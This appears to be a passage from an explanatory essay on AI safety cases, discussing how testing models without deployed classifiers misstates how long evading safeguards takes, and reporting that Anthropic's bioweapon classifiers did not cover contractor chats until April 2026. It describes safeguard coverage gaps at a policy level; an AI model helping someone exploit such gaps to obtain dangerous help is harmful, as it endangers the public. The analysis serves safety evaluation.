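OpenAI ran these tests on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product. The tests show how much refusal training contributes, but an evasion time based on them would underestimate how long someone using ChatGPT would need.

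#### Safeguards that are switched off

A developer can also make the opposite mistake if it tests stronger safeguards than it uses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A contractor who wanted dangerous help would still have had to overcome the model's refusal training, but not the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the deployed ones, so a developer would have to separately calculate the risk from users whose chats the classifiers don't cover.
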